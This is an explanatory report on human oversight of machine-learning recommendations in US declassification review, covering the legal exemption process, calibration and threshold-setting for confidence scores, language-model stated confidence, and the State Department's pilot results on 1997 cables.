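# Human oversight of AI-recommended declassification decisions: confidence, accountability and deference

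## How declassification review works and where a machine recommendation enters

Declassification review means examining a classified record to decide whether it can be released to the public or must stay protected. The records are usually decades old and include embassy cables (formal written reports that diplomats send home), war plans and intelligence assessments. For most of the history of declassification review, people did this work by reading the pages. Since 2023, the US State Department has also run machine-learning software over its old cables. The software recommends releasing some and keeping others secret, which raises the question of what the official who approves the result has checked.

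Such a recommendation enters a legal procedure that long predates it. The present system of automatic declassification began with an order President Clinton signed in April 1995 to release huge numbers of old records quickly. According to David's *Can We Finally See Those Records?*, later orders pushed back its deadlines and added grounds for secrecy, and relatively few high-level records reached the public. The current version is Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009. It still applied in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, cited it as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). ISOO's later notices, listed up to early November (ISOO, 2026), mention neither an amendment nor a successor. This doesn't prove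 that there has been none, but a new order would probably have produced a notice.

### One cable's path

Suppose that in March 2001 a US embassy reports a private conversation with a foreign minister in a cable, one paragraph of which repeats information from the CIA. The embassy marks the cable Secret. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) defines the three classification levels by the harm that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who first classifies a piece of information also sets a date for its declassification, up to 25 years ahead. If the official sets no date, the classification lapses after 10 years (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

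Section 3.3 of the order, as published by ISOO, also sets a general rule. A classified record of permanent historical value loses its classification on 31 December of the year it turns 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. For the invented cable, that date is 31 December 2026.

To keep any of it secret for longer, State needs an exemption, a legal ground for protecting a record, or part of one, past the automatic date. The order lets an agency head exempt specific information if its release would "clearly and demonstrably" be expected to do one of nine things:

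1. expose a human source, a relationship with a foreign intelligence service, or a usable intelligence method;
2. help someone develop, make or use weapons of mass destruction;
3. impair US cryptologic (code-making and code-breaking) systems;
4. impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a US weapon;
5. reveal war plans that remain in effect;
6. cause serious harm to relations with a foreign government or to current diplomacy;
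7. weaken the protection of the President and other protected people;
8. seriously impair emergency plans, or reveal current weak points in infrastructure;
9. break a statute, treaty or international agreement.

An agency that wants the exemption must give notice at least a year before the deadline. According to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*, the exemption takes effect only after the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a body of experts and senior officials, approves it. Without that approval, the records are declassified.

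An agency can submit a declassification guide that specifies what it wants to keep classified. Once the panel approves the guide, the agency's reviewers apply it to individual records, so the panel does not need to rule on each cable. ISOO (2026) lists what each agency may exempt. State can use six of the nine grounds for exempting records at 25 years, but has no approval for cryptology, weapons technology or war plans. Its guide dates from December 2018, although the National Archives requires agencies to review and update their guides at least every five years.

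So the reviewer of the 2001 cable has to decide whether any passage falls under one of State's six grounds, as the guide describes them, which is a narrower question than whether the cable looks sensitive. The minister's confidences might, if releasing them could still seriously harm relations with his country. The order also forbids withholding information solely because of the type of document it is in, so the reviewer has to go by content.

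The machine recommendation enters at this point. The software is trained on older cables and reviewers' decisions on them, and it predicts what a reviewer would decide about a new cable without working through the legal grounds. Jeffery Charlston, who headed the State Department division that reviews these records, wrote in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) that the algorithm does not understand the information it sorts. His colleagues had adjusted it until it mimicked earlier human results.

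The CIA has an equity in the CIA paragraph, meaning an interest in the information that gives the agency a say over its release. State must identify the paragraph before the deadline so that the CIA can review it, a process officials call a referral. Reviewers may refer information only to an agency with an approved exemption that could cover it. The National Declassification Center coordinates referrals at the National Archives. After the Center sends the referral, the CIA has one year to give a final answer. It would have three years if the referral came from one of the other centralised facilities. If the CIA doesn't answer in time, its information in the cable automatically loses protection.

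State has been cutting back the referrals it receives from other agencies. According to a July notice from ISOO (2026), these agencies no longer need to consult State about most of its information dated 2006 or earlier. The exceptions, listed in the US Department of State's *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026), include anything from State's confidential sources, classified comments about royal families, candid off-the-record remarks by foreign officials, and nuclear arms negotiations. ISOO sees such waivers as beneficial partly because less depends on an individual reviewer's judgement.

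Every deadline on this route defaults to declassification. The cable loses its classification if State finds no exemption or never reviews it, and the CIA's paragraph loses its classification if the CIA does not respond. The order allows delays of up to five years for media that are hard to review and up to three years for records that an agency accidentally overlooked. Exempt records become subject to automatic declassification again at 50 years, when the standing exceptions narrow to human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, and again at 75 years. The Obama White House's *21st Century Government* presented this as a new principle that no record may remain classified indefinitely.

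Because declassification is the default, an official who accepts a recommendation to exempt a record departs from the rule and needs a legal ground, whereas accepting a recommendation to declassify simply follows it. An official who leaves cables unexamined has, in law, released them, including any that would have qualified for protection.

After a cable is declassified, the US Department of State must still transfer it to the National Archives. The department acknowledges in its *AI Pilot Results* slides (2024) that this transfer delays public access. Other laws, such as those on privacy, may still prevent the release of parts of the cable.

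### The British procedure

Britain's comparable process is called sensitivity review. Before government records open to the public, reviewers check them for information that the government must withhold. The Public Records Act 1958 requires departments to transfer documents of historical value to a public archive within a set period, and the Freedom of Information Act 2000 sets out the grounds for withholding. These grounds cover personal information as well as national security and foreign relations, so a harmless policy file can be sensitive because it names a private citizen. The reviewer reads each document and records whether it is sensitive. If it is, the reviewer also marks the sensitive passages and the type of sensitivity, so that the department can redact those passages or close the document. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis wrote in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity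 Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (2020) that people would continue to review every document by hand for the foreseeable future. A British document therefore stays closed until someone reviews it, whereas an unreviewed American document opens by default.

### Two kinds of error

A wrongful release is the declassification of a record that should have stayed protected. Much of the harm falls on people outside the reviewing office, such as a source named in a cable or a foreign official who spoke in confidence. It also harms the government when others stop confiding in it. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a former official said careless declassification could ruin cyber exploits (software weaknesses that spies use), strain foreign relationships and cause deaths. That warning was about one official's sweeping power to declassify, and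 most cables from 2001 contain nothing so dangerous. But nobody can take back a published document, and a source may still be alive after 25 years.

A wrongful withholding is the continued classification of a record that should have been released. It harms historians and citizens who want to know what their government did. For example, the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President and Congress, says in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that it wants the government to release a summary of the intelligence on al-Qaeda that reached the President before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 17 interviews that the 9/11 Commission conducted. Both are still classified, against the Commission's stated wishes. Board members have also argued that excessive secrecy slows the sharing of intelligence inside government, so wrongful withholding also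 harms national security.

Wrongful withholding is much harder to notice than wrongful release, which can produce a news story and anger an ally. A member of the public can request a review of a particular document, but has to describe it well enough for the agency to find it. Those who appeal to the panel join a queue of more than 1,200 cases, over half of which ISOO attributes to agencies that missed their deadlines. A cautious reviewer therefore has reason to fear wrongful release more, even though the order puts the burden of justification on keeping a record secret.

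### Why agencies turned to software

In fiscal 2016 agencies reviewed about 102 million pages and declassified about 44 million of them, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). Such totals were possible because the records were on paper, which accumulates more slowly than digital records. Charlston put State's maximum at eight million mixed pages a year, or just over one terabyte. The Clinton Presidential Library holds about 4 terabytes of digital records, the George W. Bush library 80 and the Obama library 250. State will have to review only part of these records, but at its 2023 pace a volume equal to the Obama holdings alone would take more than two centuries.

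Cables reach review before email does. State reviewed over 100,000 cables a year when Charlston wrote, and he expected the number to pass 650,000 a year by 2030. Department slides from June 2024 call human review of the growing volume "unsustainable" and predict similar problems soon for classified email. The slides don't estimate the volume of email, which may be the larger problem because emails are far less structured than cables and carry attachments of every sort. ISOO counted 1,384 full-time-equivalent staff across the government in fiscal 2024 with declassification as a primary duty, of whom only 390 worked on automatic declassification.

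### Measuring a reviewer, human or machine

Whether software does this work well enough depends on how one counts its mistakes. Take 1,000 invented records, of which 100 are truly sensitive.

| | Tool recommends protection | Tool recommends release | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sensitive records | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 900 harmless records | 90 | 810 | 0.90 |

The tool's true-positive rate is the share of sensitive records it flags, here 0.80. Its true-negative rate is the share of harmless records it correctly leaves unflagged, here 0.90. If officials adopted every recommendation, they would wrongly release the 20 sensitive records the tool missed and wrongly withhold the 90 harmless records it flagged.

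Plain accuracy is misleading when most records can be released. The tool gets 890 of 1,000 records right, or 89%, but a rule that released everything would get 90% and catch no secrets. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of secrets caught and the share of releasable records correctly cleared. The tool scores 0.85 on this measure, and the release-everything rule scores 0.5, the same as chance. McDonald and colleagues report scores of 0.73 and 0.71 for two British research classifiers from 2014 and 2017, which predate modern language models. Although balanced accuracy adjusts for how common each type of record is, it still treats a missed secret and a false alarm as equally serious, and an agency may well not.

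Nobody has a definitive list of which real records are "truly sensitive". Developers train and test their software on the past decisions of human reviewers, who disagree with one another.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of records on which the two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two reviewers who each marked a random fifth of the records as sensitive would agree on 68% of them (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Values between about 0.4 and 0.6 are customarily called moderate.

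Suppose two reviewers read the same 150 documents, each marks 30 as sensitive, and their kappa is 0.55, which indicates moderate agreement. They would agree on about 86% of the documents, but each would release about 11 of the 30 that the other would protect.

Software that copied the first reviewer perfectly would, if scored against the second, have a true-positive rate of 0.64, a true-negative rate of 0.91 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.78. The balanced accuracy holds for any rate of marking, provided that both reviewers mark the same share. If experts disagree that much, even a perfect copy of one would get a mediocre score when judged against another, and the 2014 classifier's score of 0.73 would be less poor than it seems.

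State's reviewers may agree more often than this invented pair, but Charlston conceded that experts can reach conflicting results on ambiguous cables, and that the software was drawing attention to human inconsistencies and errors. If the software disagrees with a past reviewer about a cable, the reviewer may be wrong, and even if they agree, the software may have learned the reviewer's mistake.

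## What a confidence score means and how thresholds are set

The State Department's software gives every cable a confidence score from 0 to 1, which helps determine whether a person will read it. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), a poster by the department's data team, explains that a cable scoring near 0 most resembles the cables that reviewers declassified in the past, while one scoring near 1 most resembles those they exempted. The calculation doesn't include an estimate of what would happen if the cable were released.

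### How past decisions become a score

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) describes each step for a similar model, trained on 981,083 State Department cables from the 1970s. The model predicted the marking an official gave each cable when sending it. Declassification is a different decision, but the same method applies.

The software turns each cable into a row of numbers. It counts how often each word from a fixed vocabulary occurs in the text, ignoring word order, and adds the sender and recipient, the subject line, the responsible office and the topic tags. It then pairs each row with the decision an official made on that cable. During training, an algorithm gives each feature a weight and adjusts the weights until the scores fit the past decisions as closely as possible. Souza and his co-workers divided their cables into three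 parts, trained on two and tested on the third, so that the model was tested on cables that had not been used in training.

They combined seven algorithms. One of them, logistic regression, is simple enough to follow by hand. It adds up the weights of a cable's features to get a total, z, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

In an invented example, about 5% of a model's training cables were exempt. Its total starts at −3, which on its own gives a score of 0.05. A new cable contains the word "confided" (+1.4), comes from an embassy whose cables reviewers often exempted (+0.9) and discusses a trade fair (−0.3). These bring the total to −1.0 and the score to 0.27.

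That score was higher because of the embassy, which doesn't show what the cable contains. In the 1970s data, sender and recipient alone were enough to find 95% of the cables with any restrictive marking, but a third of the cables flagged this way had no such marking. Officials had marked almost 15% of cables about Middle Eastern countries Secret, compared with about 2% of those about Latin America. A model trained on such data can give a cable from Cairo a higher score than an identically worded cable from Lima. A reviewer who wants to exempt a cable has to find the information that justifies the exemption.

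Using all the features together, Souza and colleagues identified 90% of classified cables, with false positives below 11%. Those figures are for one cut-off, and a lower one would catch more classified cables but also produce more false positives.

### Confidence, accuracy, calibration and harm

Confidence is the score given to a single record. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the reviewers' decisions. Scores are calibrated when they match actual frequencies, so about one in ten of the records scored 0.1 should prove exempt.

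A tool can be accurate without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Suppose 5% of cables are exempt. A tool that gives every cable a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help separate the exempt cables from the rest. Another tool gives every exempt cable 0.6 and every other cable 0.4. With a cut-off at 0.5, it classifies every cable correctly, but its scores are badly calibrated. Anyone who took 0.4 as a 40% chance of exemption would send thousands of harmless cables to reviewers.

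An overall accuracy figure therefore gives little help in choosing a threshold. Graviss (2023), testifying to the Senate for the State Department, put the model's accuracy in testing at over 97%. But State eventually exempted only about 2% of the 1998 cables, so the release-everything rule from the earlier example would have scored about 98%. ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot* reports that Stein, a department official, said some of the remaining 3% were data-quality problems unrelated to review decisions.

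Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score doesn't measure the harm that releasing a document would cause. Two cables could both score 0.05, even though one contains an old remark about fishing quotas that might still annoy a neighbouring country and the other might identify an informant who is still alive. Both have the same chance of being exempted, but releasing the second by mistake could do far more damage. Gossip about a royal family could score 0.97 because reviewers nearly always exempt it, even though its release would cause only embarrassment.

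To test calibration, an agency takes cables the model did not train on, sorts them into groups by score, and has people decide whether to exempt each cable from declassification without seeing its score. It then compares each group's average score with the share of its cables that people exempted. Here is an invented test on 1,000 cables.

| Score | Cables | Average score | Exempt cables expected | Exempt cables found | Share found |
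|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 800 | 0.02 | 16 | 24 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 150 | 0.40 | 60 | 45 | 0.30 |
| Above 0.9 | 50 | 0.95 | 47.5 | 40 | 0.80 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and observed share, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cables in group b, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average score and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that proved exempt. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.15, or about 0.03, which looks excellent even though the lowest-scoring group, the one an agency would want to release unread, contains 50% more exempt cables than the scores predicted. Because exemptions are so rare, a gap of one percentage point in that group matters more than a gap of fifteen in the highest-scoring group, but the ECE gives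 the two gaps about the same weight.

The ECE also depends on how records are grouped. The Brier score avoids this by averaging the squared difference between each record's score and its outcome (1 for exempt, 0 for not exempt), so lower values are better. Both measures average over all records, so an agency needs to check the low-scoring records separately.

If the low scores prove too low, the agency can correct them, for instance by treating 0.02 as 0.03. But checking very small probabilities takes a lot of reading. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 cables in a group are exempt, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen cables and find no exemptions. State's first check of cables marked for release covered 1,587. State compared the agreement it expected with the agreement it found, which is a coarse test of calibration. Reviewers can also cause a mismatch,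 and the department traced one to reviewers who had misread their guidance.

### When to leave a record to a person

An agency can use a calibrated score to work out which records need human review. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the theory to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. Chow gave the classifier a reject option, which let it decline to decide a case for a fixed penalty. In declassification, that penalty is a reviewer's time.

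Let p be the chance that a record is exempt, R the cost of a wrongful release, W the cost of a wrongful withholding and V the cost of one human review. The agency has three choices:

- Releasing the record unread costs R if the record is exempt and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is pR.
- Withholding it unread costs W if the record is not exempt, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W.
- Reviewing it costs V either way, assuming that the reviewer decides correctly.

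The agency should take whichever costs least. It should release unread when pR is below V, withhold unread when (1 − p)W is below V, and otherwise send the record to a person. Rearranged, this gives two thresholds:

$$\text{release if } p < \frac{V}{R}, \qquad \text{withhold if } p > 1 - \frac{V}{W}$$

The rule works only if the cost of review, V, is low enough that the release threshold is below the withholding threshold. If R and W are equal, V must be less than half of either. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same assumption, setting the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of rejection (declining to classify) below 0.5. Above 0.5, choosing at random would have a lower average cost than asking a person.

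Suppose V is 1 and R and W are both 10. The release threshold is 1/10, or 0.10, and the withholding threshold is 1 − 1/10, or 0.90. If the cost of a wrongful release rises to 1,000 and the other costs stay the same, the release threshold falls to 0.001. The table shows the expected cost of each choice for four cables.

| Chance exempt | Release unread, R = 10 | Release unread, R = 1,000 | Withhold unread, W = 10 | Review |
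|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 9.995 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 50 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 400 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 950 | 0.5 | 1 |

At R = 10, the agency releases a cable that has a 5% chance of being exempt, but at R = 1,000 the expected harm from releasing it is 50 times the cost of reading it, so the agency reads it first.

State's thresholds are 0.10 and 0.90, the same as in the first calculation. If the scores are calibrated, these thresholds suit an agency that considers a wrongful release ten times as bad as one review and no worse than a wrongful withholding. If a review costs $10 in staff time, a wrongful release counts as $100 of harm. That may be about right for a diplomat's complaint in a 25-year-old cable, but it is far too low for an informant's name.

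No single value of R fits every cable, so a better rule would estimate the harm for each record as well as the chance of exemption. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that the choice of which language model outputs to review should depend on the likely harm, the effort of checking and whether a reviewer could fix the problem, as well as the chance of an error. The evidence is modest. On the paper's benchmark, when reviewers could check a fifth of the outputs, ranking them by risk alone did nearly as well on one measure as ranking them by the value of review. Ranking by the value of review did better on another measure, partly because of the benchmark's assumptions about which errors people could act on. A simple way to apply this to cables would be to use a lower release threshold for any cable that mentions a confidential source.

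Chow's assumption that review always gives the right answer is also generous. If reviewers catch only 64% of exempt records, as in the earlier example of two reviewers in moderate agreement, each review prevents less harm. If we ignore their false alarms, the release threshold rises from V/R to V/(0.64R), or from 0.10 to about 0.16, which is a reason to let the machine release more records without review.

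A bigger difficulty is that p has to be accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Earlier work cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong. Mistaking a p of 0.002 for 0.0005 makes no difference if the release threshold is 0.10, but if the threshold is 0.001, a cable that should have gone to a reviewer is released unread.

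### Setting thresholds by a target error rate

State started from a target error rate rather than from costs. According to Stehle and colleagues, the team chose thresholds that gave an error rate of 1% in testing. An agency using this approach sets the error rate it will tolerate, then lets the machine decide as many records as it can within that limit.

In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared this method with Chow's and with one that fixes the share of cases the machine must decide. They proved that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the machine decides the cases with the lowest expected loss and passes the rest on. Only the cut-off differs, though this difference can matter a great deal for declassification.

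Suppose 9,000 cables each have a 0.002 chance of being exempt and another 1,000 each have a 0.08 chance. Releasing all 10,000 unread would wrongly release about 98, just inside a 1% target. About 80 of those would come from the smaller group. If the harm from one wrongful release is equivalent to the effort of 100 reviews, reading the 1,000 riskier cables would take 1,000 reviews and prevent harm equivalent to about 8,000. But the agency can meet the target without reading them, because the 9,000 safer cables bring down the average.

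A target has practical advantages. An agency can check it against a sample, and officials can discuss it without deciding how many hours of review a damaged alliance is worth. Franc and his co-authors acknowledge that losses are hard to compare when they are measured in different units. If staff time is the main constraint, an agency might work out how many cables its reviewers can read and give them the most doubtful ones. Even so, every threshold implies a judgment, stated or not, about how bad a wrongful release is compared with a review. An agency that releases cables with calibrated scores up to 0.10 is treating a wrongful release as no worse than ten reviews.

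The amount of human review a threshold requires depends on how the scores are distributed. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, simulated systems with two thresholds and found regions where extra human review brought very little improvement. If most cables score very close to 0 or 1, an agency can widen the band between the thresholds with little extra reading. If thousands score between 0.001 and 0.10, a stricter release threshold could bring back much of the workload the software was meant to remove.

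### Records that the score handles badly

A cable might report lunch with "a friend at the agriculture ministry" when a newspaper of the time had named the only official who met the Americans that day. Only someone who knows about the newspaper could identify the source, and the cable's wording is like that of many harmless reports. Souza and his co-workers give a similar case, the ordinary travel booking or visa application of someone on a sensitive mission. *Archives and AI* (2021) describes archival scholars' general objection that a document's subject can't settle whether it is sensitive, because so much depends on how people produced and used it. A human reviewer without the outside knowledge would miss the source too, but an experienced one might become suspicious, whereas a low score gives nobody a reason to look.

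Records that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret together. One cable gives the date of a flight, another books a hotel and a third asks for a car at a military airfield. Each deserves a low score, and the model scores each separately. Chow's rule has the same limit, since p and R describe one record at a time. Sending more cables to reviewers would help only if the same person read all three, or if someone searched for connections between them.

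A topic missing from the training years causes a different problem. In a model that counts words from a fixed vocabulary, a new name or codeword has no weight. The invented model above would start at −3, add nothing for the unfamiliar words and, if the rest of the cable was bland, produce a score of 0.05, which falls in the release band. With no evidence either way, the score reflects only how rare exemptions were in the past. Ideally, unfamiliar cables would score in the middle and go to a person, but a model like this does not guarantee it.

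Sensitivities change as well as topics. A government that was touchy about an old dispute may have fallen, and a forgotten border may matter again. Data scientists call such changes drift, and they gradually make decisions from earlier years a poorer guide. Charlston wrote in Perspectives on History (2023) that State's reviewers first read a sample of the 1998 cables, and the data team then retrained the model on their decisions to take in new topics and the concerns of 2023. This works for any change common enough to appear in the sample, but a topic that occurs in 20 of 120,000 cables will probably appear once or not at all in a random 2% sample.

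State's model predicts only whether State would want an exemption, so a cable can correctly score 0.03 and still contain a CIA paragraph that State must refer to the CIA. Charlston wrote that such material also confused the algorithm, and that State had long used keyword searches to find it. Those searches need to cover low-scoring cables too.

The last difficulty is that past decisions can be inconsistent or wrong. If reviewers exempted half of the cables of some type and released the other half, with no difference in content to explain it, the best possible score for the next one is 0.5. That score accurately describes the reviewers' record but doesn't help decide whether to release the cable. A model that has learned a consistent mistake from reviewers will still appear well calibrated, because the calibration test treats the same reviewers' decisions as correct.

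Souza and his co-workers examined the unclassified cables that their model had scored as most likely to be classified. They found hundreds with the wrong marking in the database, so many of the model's apparent errors were errors in the records. The text of one cable, about Japan's sensitivity to US inspection of its nuclear facilities, showed that it had originally been Confidential. Other cables had arrived as Secret and gone on to another post as Unclassified. Some had never been classified, but experts with security clearances said they would have been highly sensitive at the time. These included an informant's account of the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son.

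*Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) uses the 251,287 US cables that WikiLeaks published and calls their markings uniquely reliable because trained officials applied them. The errors that Souza and his co-workers found make that claim hard to accept.

### When a language model states its own confidence

A review tool can also use a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, which needs no training on an agency's past decisions. A developer can prompt the model for a decision on whether a passage qualifies for protection, along with a confidence score. The model generates the score, such as "95%", as text like the rest of its reply, and the score isn't based on how often the model's answers about similar passages were correct.

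Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models questions from six sets, including law-school logic puzzles and science trivia. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap was widest on hard questions. In one test, each model guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then stated the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, the models averaged 34% confidence, but the chance was 10% according to US life tables. When it meant within 20 years, they were underconfident, averaging 81% when the chance was 92%. If the same pattern holds for classified records, stated confidence will be least reliable on the difficult records that a threshold is supposed to send to people.

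Five of the models were reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering. They were much better calibrated in the lifespan test, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. The best model's calibration would be respectable by the standards of many trained classifiers.

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether it has this ability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and computed their Brier scores, where lower is better. Someone who guessed at random among four answers and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, came last at 0.367, so an agency can't assume that a newer model will be better calibrated.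 Neither study used government records, and companies have since released stronger models than most of those tested in either one, so an agency would have to test its chosen model on its own documents.

Evidence from tasks closer to document review is mostly discouraging. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) tested models that selected scientific abstracts for literature reviews. Those that found nearly all the relevant abstracts were often among the worst calibrated. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a study of patient records, a model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.278 and overstated the remaining error rate. Anyone who relied on it to decide when errors had fallen below 5% would have reviewed 84% of patients, when 63% would have been enough. Poor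 calibration can therefore waste reviewers' time as well as let mistakes through. A separately calibrated estimate in the same study followed the true error rate closely.

A model's confidence scores can also depend on how its instructions are worded. *PRAIB* (2026) tested models as reviewers of scientific papers, with confidence rated on a scale of 1 to 5. Adding reviewing guidelines to the instructions moved nearly 27% of GPT-5's ratings from 4 to 3, and none of the models gave 1 or 2 more than a handful of times in a thousand. A threshold that an agency sets under one set of instructions may no longer be suitable if those instructions change.

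Secrecy could lead agencies to use weaker models. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, note that law or politics often prevents governments from sending unreviewed documents to an outside company. Their model, small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, looked for sentences protected by the US freedom-of-information exemption for internal deliberation, which is a different test from classification. The best version found 80% of the protected sentences, but only 54% of the sentences it flagged were protected. It answered with a 0 or a 1, so there was no probability to compare with a threshold. Asking for a probability might not help, because *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models of roughly this size state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A government with its own secure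 data centre could run a larger model.

Models may contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence provides. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that tracked accuracy well and had almost no relation to the models' stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced exaggerated confidence to particular components in two models and improved calibration by intervening on them. Both methods require access to a model's internal workings. An agency has that access if it runs an open model on its own machines, but generally not if it rents a commercial one. Neither paper tested its method on classified records.

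For now, the more practical remedy is to have people decide a sample and replace the stated figures with observed frequencies. This is harder with language models than with trained classifiers because language models favour round numbers. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models in the lifespan test were multiples of 5%, as were 61% of those from reasoning models. A release threshold of 0.001 falls between two values that such a model hardly ever uses. If a model gives 700 cables the same 5% chance of exemption and reviewers find that 7 of them are exempt, the agency can correct the figure to 1%, but the correction applies to all 700 and does not show which 7 need protection. If one wrongful release is as bad as having to do 1,000 reviews, people will have to read all 700 cables.

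## How programmes in use divide records between machine and reviewer

The State Department has published figures on how many cables its software marked for release, how many of those cables human reviewers checked, and how often the reviewers and the software disagreed. With these figures, readers can follow the 1998 cables from the first score to the final decision.

### The work the software took over

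Before 2023, a team of about six people reviewed cables year-round. In FedScoop's *The Department of State's pilot project approach to AI adoption*, three State Department officials explain that the team began with the cables most likely to need an exemption and in most years didn't get through the rest. Between 112,000 and 133,000 cables came due for each year from 1995 to 1997. Unreviewed cables lose their classification by default, so some were already being declassified unread. The software should therefore be compared with this partial review, not with a careful reading of every page.

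Reviewers found the risky cables partly through keyword searches. Eric Stein, who ran the department's information services, described the drawbacks to the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Advisory Committee (Office of Government Information Services, *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2023). His staff kept a list of what they called "dirty words", some of which were themselves classified. A short acronym on the list could turn up inside an ordinary word and flag a harmless cable. The searches also missed variants that nobody had typed in, such as a person's job title in place of a name. Stein said the trained model picks up these variants.

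Stein wondered whether the results justified the effort. Reviewers usually declassified 98% to 99% of what they read, and he wanted to move some of them to other work. He drew up a pilot as part of a course on AI for senior officials, and the pilot ran from October 2022 to January 2023. Five data scientists built the model. Developing and training it cost about $400,000, according to Federal News Network, an outlet that covers US agencies. The officials writing in FedScoop expected it to save almost $8 million in labour over ten years.

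### The test on the 1997 cables

The data scientists trained the model on decisions that reviewers had made in 2020 and 2021 about Confidential and Secret cables from 1995 and 1996. They then ran it on cables from 1997, which people had reviewed in 2022, and compared its decisions with the reviewers' decisions. Stein told the committee that this approach assumed the human decisions were perfect, and he acknowledged the risk.

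The first runs matched the reviewers' decisions only 50% to 60% of the time. The model gave odd results for cables that looked fine to release, and the team traced the problem to how the database stored them. Staff also had to clean up the names of embassies and consulates.

Officials have since given different figures for the final agreement rate, from 96% to 99%, so the counts are a better guide. The counts come from the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023), slides for the same committee meeting.

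| Model's prediction, 1997 cables | Cables | Same as reviewer | Different | Share the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 | 99.29% |
| Exempt | 883 | 719 | 164 | 81.43% |
| Undecided | 28,433 | | | |

The 99.29% is high partly because nearly every cable in the group was harmless. Reviewers had exempted 3.47% of the 78,023 test cables, or about 2,700. The model marked 719 of those for exemption, left about 1,640 undecided, which a person would have read, and marked the other 346 for release. If the department had relied on the release predictions alone, it would have released about one in eight exempt cables unread.

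The slides also compare the model's overall accuracy, 98.97%, with the 96.53% the department would have achieved by declassifying everything. Only the first figure excludes the cables the model left undecided. On the 49,590 cables for which the model made a prediction, declassifying everything would have been right 97.85% of the time, only about one percentage point less than the model.

The model was more useful for deciding which cables reviewers should read. About 5.8% of the undecided cables were exempt, compared with 0.7% of those marked for release, so a reviewer would have found exempt cables about eight times as often in the undecided pile.

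Charlston, the head of the reviewing division, wasn't worried by the lower figure for exemptions. He wrote in his American Historical Association article that the model was designed to be overprotective. A person reads every cable it marks for exemption, so a wrongly marked cable takes some time to read but need not stay secret.

The earlier reviewer may also have been wrong in some of the 346 conflicts. David Kirby, who manages the department's electronic archive, told the advisory committee that his colleagues took the disputed cables back to the reviewers, who agreed with the model in many cases, though he gave no count. The reviewers knew that these cables were in dispute. Kirby did not say whether they also knew which answer had come from the machine, which might have made them more likely to agree with it.

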